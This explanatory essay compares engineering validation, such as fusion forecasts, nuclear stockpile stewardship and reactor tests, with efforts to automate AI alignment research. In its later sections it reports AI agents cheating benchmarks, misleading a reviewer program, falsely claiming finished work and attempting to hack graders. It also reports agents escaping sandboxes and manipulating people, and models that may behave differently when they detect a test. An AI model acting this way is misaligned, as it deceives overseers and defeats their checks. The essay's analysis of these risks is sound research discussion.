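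This time some of the laboratory's scientists had forecast success. In August 2021 a shot had produced 1.35 MJ, close to ignition, and the laboratory then repeated it several times with the same target design. From the variation in the results, the forecasters could estimate how much small flaws in the capsules and laser pulses affected the outcome. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), the team combined these repeats with simulations and a neural network to calculate how a slightly different design would perform with the same kinds of flaws. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), published in Science, puts the probability of ignition calculated before the shot at more than 70%. Digital Watch's *Scientists used AI model to anticipate fusion success ahead of experiment* gives it as 74%, based on more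 than 150,000 simulations.

One success is weak evidence that the method works. The result favours the 74% forecast over a forecast of 50% by only about 1.5 to 1. Still, the 74% forecast was better founded than the predictions of 2009. It was based on shots that had almost worked on the same machine, it covered only a small change to their design, and its uncertainty came from measurements. The neural network made the calculation fast enough to run many times, but producing the shots that the forecast was based on took more than ten years of experiments.

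### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States set off more than 1,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and September 1992, then stopped full nuclear tests. For the next three decades, its weapons laboratories had to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, without exploding any of them. This makes nuclear weapons the clearest case of a field that had to continue without the full-scale tests it once had.

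Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced the tests, combines several kinds of partial test. Technicians take some warheads apart each year and look for corrosion, cracks and other damage. In Nevada, scientists use explosives to compress plutonium in experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. X-ray machines photograph imploding mock warheads that contain another metal in place of the plutonium. NIF was built largely for this programme, because it can briefly produce temperatures and pressures similar to those in a nuclear explosion. Scientists use supercomputer codes to connect the results, and the laboratory directors report each year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

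Before designers trust a simulation code on an ageing warhead, they check that it reproduces measurements from nuclear tests done decades ago. They already know the test results when they make these comparisons, and older codes contained factors that designers had adjusted until the results matched. The main reason for confidence is that the warheads in service came from tested designs, so the codes have to predict only the effects of small changes.

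The laboratories judge those changes by comparing margins with uncertainties. The first stage of a thermonuclear weapon has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the first stage is expected to release 10 units, the second needs at least 7, and the calculation is uncertain by 1.5. The margin is 3, twice the uncertainty. If ageing cuts the expected output to 9 and raises the uncertainty to 2, the margin only equals the uncertainty, and the laboratory should repair the weapon or study it further.

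The laboratories can sometimes measure what they would otherwise have to extrapolate. Plutonium damages itself slowly as it decays, and nobody has samples much older than the weapons programme. Scientists therefore added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to the metal, which then accumulated many decades of damage within a few years. The results suggested that the plutonium parts would last much longer than many had feared. This method still assumes that fast damage has the same effects as slow damage, but forecasting from new metal alone would require broader assumptions.

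Some critics doubt that the confidence can last. Each repair may be minor, but after several, a warhead can differ noticeably from the one the laboratory tested. Most of the designers who saw real tests have retired, and the uncertainty in the comparison comes partly from the codes whose reliability is in question. Other critics think the weapons are simple to maintain. They argue that the laboratories should inspect them and remake worn parts exactly as before, and that elaborate codes mainly encourage changes to designs that work.

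NIF's failure in 2012 gives the first group limited support. Its forecasts also used data from nuclear explosions, but its targets were a new design at a new scale. On this evidence, the codes are probably reliable for small changes to tested warheads and much less so for a new kind of warhead. But nobody can directly check even their reliability for small changes. Airlines would soon notice if Boeing's calculations were wrong, whereas a flaw in a warhead could remain hidden as long as nobody explodes one.

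### What makes an extrapolation safer

A model is easier to trust in new conditions if the parts that matter there are basic physical laws. Conservation of energy holds in a reactor of any size, but a fitted formula for friction between steam and water may not. Most engineering simulation codes contain both, so a user has to find out which fitted parts the new prediction depends on. Predicting how a long metal wing bends relies mostly on well-known mechanics, while predicting the strength of a bonded carbon-fibre joint relies on measurements of similar joints.

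Staying inside the tested range is safer, but it is hard when a model has many inputs. If each of 20 inputs independently has a 90% chance of being within its tested range, the chance that all 20 are is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. In a complicated system, nearly every new case is therefore an extrapolation in some respect. Engineers have to judge which inputs matter, as with Crater, where only the debris size was outside the tested range.

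Blind predictions are the best check on that judgement, provided the test resembles the new conditions. A simulation code could predict a hundred small gas explosions correctly and still fail on a large one. It also takes several predictions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, especially if the forecasts are probabilities.

A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the model's error. A safety factor of 1.5 covered the errors in the wing calculations, but it would not have covered a prediction that was wrong by a factor of five, as the fusion codes' predictions were in 2011. In a new field, engineers may have no evidence of how large a margin they need.

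Where they can, engineers avoid large extrapolations by moving in steps. Test pilots fly a new aircraft slowly at first, compare the measurements with the calculations, and go faster only when the two agree. Each flight extends the validated range a little, which keeps the next extrapolation small. This takes time that a faster computer can't save, and it works only if a wrong prediction at one step does limited damage. The builders of a waste repository that has to last for thousands of years can't work this way, so the objections of Oreskes and colleagues are much stronger for a repository than for an aircraft wing.

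## What AI has sped up in alignment research so far

Engineers spent decades gradually extending the range of conditions their models were validated for. Some AI researchers hope to avoid a similar wait by having AI agents do years of alignment research in months, so that safety work keeps pace with AI capabilities.

Whether alignment research keeps pace with capability research, the work that makes AI systems more able, depends on how much AI speeds up each. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of work at the human pace, and developers at their old pace would need 10 years to build a system that is dangerous without that work. Alignment research would then have to speed up twice as much as capability research to finish in time. If AI speeds up both fivefold, developers finish in two years and alignment researchers in four. People disagree about how many years each would really take.

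Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced the best-known plan to automate alignment research in July 2023. Their new team at OpenAI would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. They aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, but OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Researchers at Anthropic are now testing a more gradual version, in which each model helps to align a slightly more capable successor. In a more modest version, people still supply the ideas and AI agents run the experiments.

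### Agents against ten known failures

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce each of ten known alignment failures. Four were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring). The others were deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. Researchers had already built benchmarks (sets of test cases with a scoring rule) for all ten.

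The search for a remedy went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
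4. The agent trained a small open model with the method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it. They then started again with new proposals, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

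A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks gives 50%, while closing 90%, 55% and 5% gives only 29%, although the ordinary average is also 50%.

A method also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. It failed if the trained model's 95% range on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction following lay entirely below the original model's range. This rule catches only clear losses. A method that lowered a score from 60% to 55% would pass if each score were uncertain by 3 points either way, because the ranges would overlap.

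The agents made progress on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues had hidden one benchmark per failure from them, and the leading method beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, so they needed a fresh test and used Petri, a program that puts a model through adversarial conversations and looks for bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of these audits, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

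When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Similarly, calibrating the aluminium bar model to a single measurement produced a model that fitted only that bar. Training against several different benchmarks made this kind of overfitting less likely, but someone had to build those benchmarks first.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded those attempts from the reported results. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

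Chen and colleagues first published the study in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" from the title, added "Well-characterized", and removed a remark that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. These changes make the paper more accurate, since fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

### Thirty ideas from human researchers

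For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on the same problems. The researchers had 2.5 years' experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours.

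The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each described a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from every trial. A car designer who had to submit one body structure without crash-testing it would also do badly against a team that could crash-test 150. The strongest researchers at the leading companies might also have done better, given more time and more incentive.

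The agents' score also benefits from luck, because it is the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would probably be about 5 points above their true score. There were only about four human ideas per failure, and the best of four would be about 2 points above it.

The saving in cost is much clearer than the saving in time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. But the agents took about as long to beat the best human idea as a person had to come up with one, and nobody measured how long a human team would have needed to match the agents' final result with the same benchmarks and processors.

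Starting from a submitted human idea did not help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 further runs where they had to start from one as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of what people had published, so the agents still depended on human ideas.

### Twice the pace in capability research

The most ambitious attempt to measure a speed-up across a whole company was about capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 who reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure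 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

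Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

The index measures what models can do, so even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show how fast alignment research is going. A model can become much more capable without becoming more likely to act as its developers intend. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which bears more directly on whether safety can keep up, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

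The division matters because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains the effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra then assumes that

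research output = √(labour × computing for experiments).

With the same computing power, labour has to increase fourfold to double output and ninefold to triple it. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

If the same formula held for alignment, safety researchers who worked ten times as fast would produce only about 3.2 times as much with the same computing power, and about 2.2 times as much if their company halved their share of it. The formula is very rough, but it shows how alignment could still fall behind even if a company sped up its safety staff as much as its other researchers.

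Self-reported speed-ups need caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that an earlier model, Mythos, had made the company's staff four times as productive. METR's later findings make large gains more believable, but they don't confirm what staff said about Mythos.

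A controlled experiment avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Speeding up a script is also not safety work, but the same design could be used with an alignment task that has an agreed score.

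### From toy models to real ones

Most estimates of how much AI has sped up safety work itself come from people describing their own projects. The post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is unusually informative because it includes a correction made two months later. Its author works in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), on a team that was trying to split networks into simpler parts. Most of the work was running many variants of a method on toy models, looking at the measurements, adjusting the settings and running it again.

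The post argues that agents too weak to have good high-level ideas could still take over much of this routine. Its author had once thought that making safety research ten times faster would require dangerously capable AI. Six to twelve months of work on better tools, without better models, might make the project three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Over the previous month or two, the author had noticed a speed-up of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times.

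Then the team moved from toy models to real ones. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measurements became harder to interpret, and the researchers had to think more carefully about which variants to try. The author cut the forecast speedup for the project to 1.5 to 2 times, but still believed that better tools could have sped up the earlier work by a factor of three to five.

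The share of the work that agents can take over explains most of such a drop. If they do a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k).

If agents work ten times as fast as people and can do 80% of the project, it goes 3.6 times as fast. If they can do only 45%, it goes 1.7 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could not raise this above about 1.8. Someone who replied to the post agrees that researchers waste a great deal of time on menial tasks, but does not find those tasks easy to hand over to agents.

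One researcher's forecasts are weak evidence about a whole field, and projects differ. The researcher considered the original project more conceptual than most safety research, and so expected larger gains elsewhere. But most useful alignment methods will have to move from toy models to real ones, and in this case the expected gain fell by more than half with that move.

### Which kind of research speeds up first

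Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in their own research. Their agents could try so many methods because each trial took about 30 minutes and the benchmarks gave an immediate score. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to run 150 trials, instead of the two days allowed in the study. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

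Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Capability research also involves many such decisions, but its results are usually easier to score than those of alignment research.

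The gap may not be large. Much alignment research is writing code and training models, so the same agents can help with it, as they did in the study of ten failures. Forecasts that alignment will lag could also be wrong, since forecasts about AI research have been poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

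Still, companies and evaluators have much more evidence of acceleration in capabilities than in alignment research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the example where alignment needs 20 years and capabilities take 10, doubling the pace of capabilities would require alignment research to go four times as fast as it used to. None of the estimates for safety work comes from a measurement that could show whether it is going that fast.

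### Finding, proving and discovering with AI agents

Simulation helped engineers most in finding remedies for known hazards, and AI agents seem to be following the same pattern. They searched mainly among published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on earlier research. In the one test where Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Requiring more novel methods worked much better against power seeking in the Petri audits but worse against sycophancy.

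Agents have done less to speed up proof. Hidden benchmarks and Petri audits can be run quickly and help researchers reject bad methods, but proving a remedy in the sense used for cars and reactors requires evidence from conditions close to the real ones. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model may go through. They also caution that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

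In the experiment closest to real conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet had been optimising for a Petri audit of the ten failures, and the final score came from the same kind of audit, so the result provides little evidence about other failures.

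Discovery is where there is the least evidence that AI has sped up research. An agent that improves benchmark scores can't start until someone has noticed a failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues propose, as future research, training models to predict new failures from what happened in earlier generations. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research, including inventing new evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

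## Whether alignment research can check its results as engineers did

Engineers used crash and airflow simulations long before they fully trusted them, because crash tests and wind tunnels would catch many of the mistakes. AI agents can now find candidate remedies for alignment failures quickly. How useful that speed is depends on whether researchers have a comparable way to catch the agents' mistakes.

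### How far the comparison holds

The comparison between simulation and automated research assumes that both replace slow work, make candidate solutions easier to produce, and need their results checked independently.

Simulation replaced physical trials, whereas AI agents replace researchers' labour. Engineers still had the ideas, but they tested them on a computer instead of a prototype. AI agents have ideas, write code and interpret results, but somebody still has to train and test a model to see whether an idea works, and a faster agent doesn't shorten that trial. However, the trial is closer to the real thing than a simulation is. A crash simulation solves equations that may describe the metal wrongly, while an agent that trains a small language model is experimenting on a real one. A larger or later model may not respond in the same way, so the small model is more like a wind tunnel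 model than a calculation.

Computer simulation and AI agents both make it easy to try many candidates. BMW ran around 90,000 crash simulations for one car, and the agents that Chen and colleagues studied could try out a method with only about 30 minutes of training. But the more candidates a team tries against the same test, the more likely it is that the winner scored well because of a flaw in the test.

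The comparison is weakest on whether the checks are independent. A wind tunnel and a flow solver can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons. The tunnel's errors can come from its walls and supports, and the solver's from its turbulence model, so agreement between them is evidence that the result is right. In automated research, the model that proposes a method and the model that reviews it may be copies of each other. A copy would probably make many of the same mistakes, so its agreement adds little evidence. Human reviewers are more independent but much slower, and they can't always tell good alignment research from bad.

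### Advantages that engineers lacked

In some ways alignment researchers are better placed to check their results than engineers were. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls experimental alignment work "an unusually empowered empirical discipline" because researchers have such good access to the AI systems they study and can test them at the speed of a computer.

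A crash test destroys the car, but a copy of an AI model can start every test in exactly the same state. Researchers can change one word of its instructions and run the test again. They can also run far more tests than engineers can. Showing that an airliner fails less than once in a billion hours would take 100 test aircraft about 3,400 years. To show with the same confidence that a model fails in less than one conversation in a billion, a developer would need 3 billion conversations without a failure. A million copies that each finished one conversation a minute would complete them in about two days.

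That result would apply only to conversations like those in the test. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) interviews Mykel Kochenderfer, an aeronautics professor whose early work led to an aircraft collision avoidance system. He wants simulated scenarios to match the real world as closely as possible, and warns that a coarse or unrealistic model can make a system look much safer or more dangerous than it is. No number of simulations can guarantee that the model didn't miss something.

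Researchers can also look inside a model by recording every number in the network while it runs, much as BMW's engineers can replay the movement of any part in a simulated crash. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which researchers traced how a model worked backwards to a false answer that it did not honestly explain in its written reasoning. They then altered the parts of the network they had identified, to check that those parts caused the behaviour. But researchers don't know what most of the numbers inside a network mean, whereas engineers know what a force on a steel beam means.

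Alignment experiments also often need less computing than capability experiments. Carlsmith mentions an important exception: if dangerous motives arise during pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, researchers may have to repeat that stage many times to learn how to avoid them.

### Conditions that nobody can stage safely

The most important test is whether a very capable AI would behave well when it had a real chance to seize power. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to the dangerous ones, which are outside the range they have tested.

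Reactor engineers couldn't stage their worst accident either, so they built smaller facilities such as Semiscale and LOFT to imitate it. An imitation is useful only if the system responds to it as it would to the real event. Water boils the same way whether or not anyone is running a test, but a language model may behave differently if it detects signs of one. Those signs can be hard to remove. For example, an AI agent setting up the test might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

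The closest engineering case is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution mainly during the test. Outside researchers helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Alignment researchers can't check an AI system this way when ordinary use is itself dangerous.

Even milder tests have caused trouble. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. One happened during a security evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) describes another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei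 heads Anthropic, which has had similar but less severe incidents. Researchers would learn more if tests were more realistic, but the agents would also have more ways to do damage.

Alignment researchers also lack a settled theory for extending their results to new cases. An engineer can use well-known mechanics to predict how a longer wing will bend. Nobody has an equivalent law for how training in one situation changes a model's behaviour in another, so researchers have to extrapolate from the cases they have observed.

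### A sensor that had to work first time

Engineers sometimes build things that work in conditions where they couldn't test them. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes colleagues who built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there first, but it worked. Byrnes, now an alignment researcher, was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021 but doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability work.

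In this account, simulation is one check among several. Engineers start by stating exactly what the device must do and where. They build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then compare those models with finite element analysis and with laboratory tests for vibration, heat, vacuum and radiation. The tests produce many measurements, not just a pass or fail, because an unexpected reading may reveal something the models leave out. Even then, engineers normally don't rely on the device until it has gone through realistic full-scale tests. They could make an exception for the solar probe because they understood the device and its surroundings so well.

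Byrnes thinks the first of these steps fails for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas). A sensor's specification can require a certain measurement every few milliseconds within a certain error. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of yet. A specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead, and Byrnes admits to having no idea how to understand those well enough.

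Testing AI in small steps as it improves is safe only if a failure at each step is survivable, or if something measurable gives warning before the dangerous step. Engineers extend a validated range in small steps, and Kochenderfer recommends this for self-driving cars. Waymo began in a few places such as San Francisco, used what it learned there to correct its simulations, and then expanded. Byrnes answers the argument that gradual improvement lets AI developers do the same by citing the old worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of some size could do that, exploding one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful would be no protection if the next one reached that size.

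One commenter on the post suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks instead. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may not be reliable when driven fast in cold rain. Another commenter points out that a data centre would run many AIs, so engineers could use redundancy, as they do when they build reliable systems from unreliable parts. That helps if the AIs fail independently, but copies of one model may not.

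### How a wrong answer could survive review

Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could help produce a safety case that is convincing and wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers a plan in which AI agents and human researchers assess each new generation of agents by estimating the probability that the new agents are not "scheming", which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the next generation. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%.

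Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear criterion of success. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is valid, but it is much harder to agree on what an experiment implies about a future model, and human judgement is consistently wrong on some such questions. The task force that split over the reactor codes in 1971 had a similar problem, but large experiments eventually settled much of that dispute.

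Researchers also can't measure alignment directly. They can't deploy a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure proxies, such as its score on an honesty test or the behaviour of a weaker model. They then have to judge how well the proxy predicts the behaviour of the AI they care about. Before 2012, fusion scientists made this kind of judgement wrongly when they relied on simulation codes that had matched experiments on much weaker lasers.

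A safety assessment also has to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that every study misses the danger if it is false. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 10%, some 17,000 times higher, even though no study has overstated its own result. Sleipner A's designers were misled in this way when they were reassured by an earlier platform on which similar skewed elements had passed review. That approval came from the same method, so it added little evidence that the method worked.

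AI agents may make this worse because they share training data and internal settings and produce too many papers for anyone to trace all the connections. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two are obviously linked.

Finally, training an agent on reviewers' feedback can leave mostly errors that the reviewers can't see. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 80. Training it on their feedback removes 72 of those 80 errors and none of the other 20. The research has improved, since only 28 errors remain. But the reviewers now see eight errors instead of 80 and may conclude that the work is 90% better, even though they can't see 20 of the remaining 28 errors (71%).

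Something similar happened at Sleipner, where the software selected the places for engineers to check by hand and left out the wall that failed. The method left it out by accident, since nobody had adjusted the software to satisfy the people checking it. But developers train AI models on human approval, and that training pushes the models towards errors that reviewers miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on two models from earlier in 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These errors are fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that more capable agents will work on questions where nobody can run a test to expose the mistake.

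Human research contains errors too, and scientists usually correct them by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to drop the idea. That error killed nobody, but if developers release a dangerous AI because they mistakenly judged it safe, they may not get a second attempt.

Bowkis and colleagues make a strong case that such errors could happen, but they provide little evidence of how common they would be. Their argument is also much weaker for problems with good tests. Chen and colleagues made this point about their own experiment, which used benchmarks to score the remedies, though people still had to choose the benchmarks. The Bowkis paper also does not imply that the problem is hopeless. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent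 pessimist, expected that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper, strongly disagreed.

### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith thinks people can automate alignment research safely, though they could fail in many ways. The first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Such an AI should be easier to build and check than an aligned superintelligence, and it would then help with the remaining alignment work.

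People can evaluate research by looking at the work itself or at the process that produced it. A reader might check a physics textbook by following the mathematics, or by asking whether its authors are competent and honest. With AI, the second approach means studying how models behave across many situations and what happens inside them. If researchers can evaluate answers to easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train a model on the easy problems and see whether it still does well on the medium ones. That gives some evidence about the hard problems, but it is an extrapolation, and it fails if the model is deliberately misleading its testers.

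How well alignment researchers can check their results depends on the kind of research. In some of it, they only have to improve a numerical score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can use experiments and mathematics to find wrong ideas, and Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this group. The remainder is conceptual, like philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people mostly have to think and argue without seeing the answer. Human experts have a much poorer record of agreeing on such questions.

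Carlsmith proposes that researchers automate experimental work first and use it to improve how they check conceptual work. For instance, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities reach the same results with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research that a model has never seen. These experiments would be close to blind predictions and would show whether AI help leads people to the truth or only makes them more confident.

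On dangerous inputs, Carlsmith argues that people often predict behaviour they have never tested. For example, someone can be confident that a friend won't stab them before handing the friend a knife. But a friend is a more familiar case than an AI, since people have known other people all their lives. Carlsmith also asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check by experiment or mathematics. For reactors, the answer is probably very little. Engineers satisfied regulators about emergency cooling without staging a full-scale accident, which supports the idea that partial tests can be enough. But this took them about two decades and relied on conservation laws that held in reactors of every size.

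The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues consider this task especially dangerous. It is unclear how much of it remains once researchers have done all the experiments they can. Little judgement is left if one decisive test covers most of the risk, but if the case depends on hundreds of indirect results, reviewers face the full problem of shared errors.

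### How much time faster thinking could save

A simple calculation shows why checking could limit the pace. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 30 years, of which 18 go on thought and analysis, eight on experiments, and four on observing systems in use. These figures are invented, as are all the speed-ups below. If the stages follow one another, the total is

18 ÷ a + 8 ÷ b + 4 ÷ c,

where a, b and c are the speed-ups of the three kinds of work. With AI that speeds up thought 20 times and experiments three times, but can't speed up observation, the total is 0.9 + 2.7 + 4, or about 7.6 years.

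| Assumption | Thought (years) | Experiments (years) | Observation (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Speed-ups of 20, 3 and 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited speed in thought alone | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Experiments 10 times as fast instead of 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Better thinking halves the experiments needed | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| People spend 1.8 years checking the AI's analysis | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4 | 9.4 |
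| The 30 years split 10, 12 and 8 instead | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 12.5 |

The last five rows change one thing at a time, and all but the third row use the speed-ups of 20, 3 and 1 unless they state otherwise. Infinitely fast thinking alone saves less time than moderate speed-ups in both thinking and experiments. Raising the speed-up in thinking from 20 to 100 saves less than nine months. The row on human checking assumes that people review the analysis in a tenth of the time they would have needed to do it, but the review still takes twice as long as the AI's thinking.

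Someone more hopeful could fairly object that the four years of observation could be shortened, because researchers might learn more from observing a million copies for a day than one system for years. That would work for failures that appear within a conversation, but not for those that develop slowly, such as changes in an AI's behaviour over months of work, or the effects of many AIs on one another and on the people around them. The stages could also overlap, which would shorten the total.

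The example gives a fourfold speed-up, twice the pace that METR estimated for capability progress at Anthropic. That pace would still be too slow if dangerous systems were two years away.

### One more year or many

Nobody knows the real figures for this calculation, and people close to the field disagree widely about how much time it needs. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but calls current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

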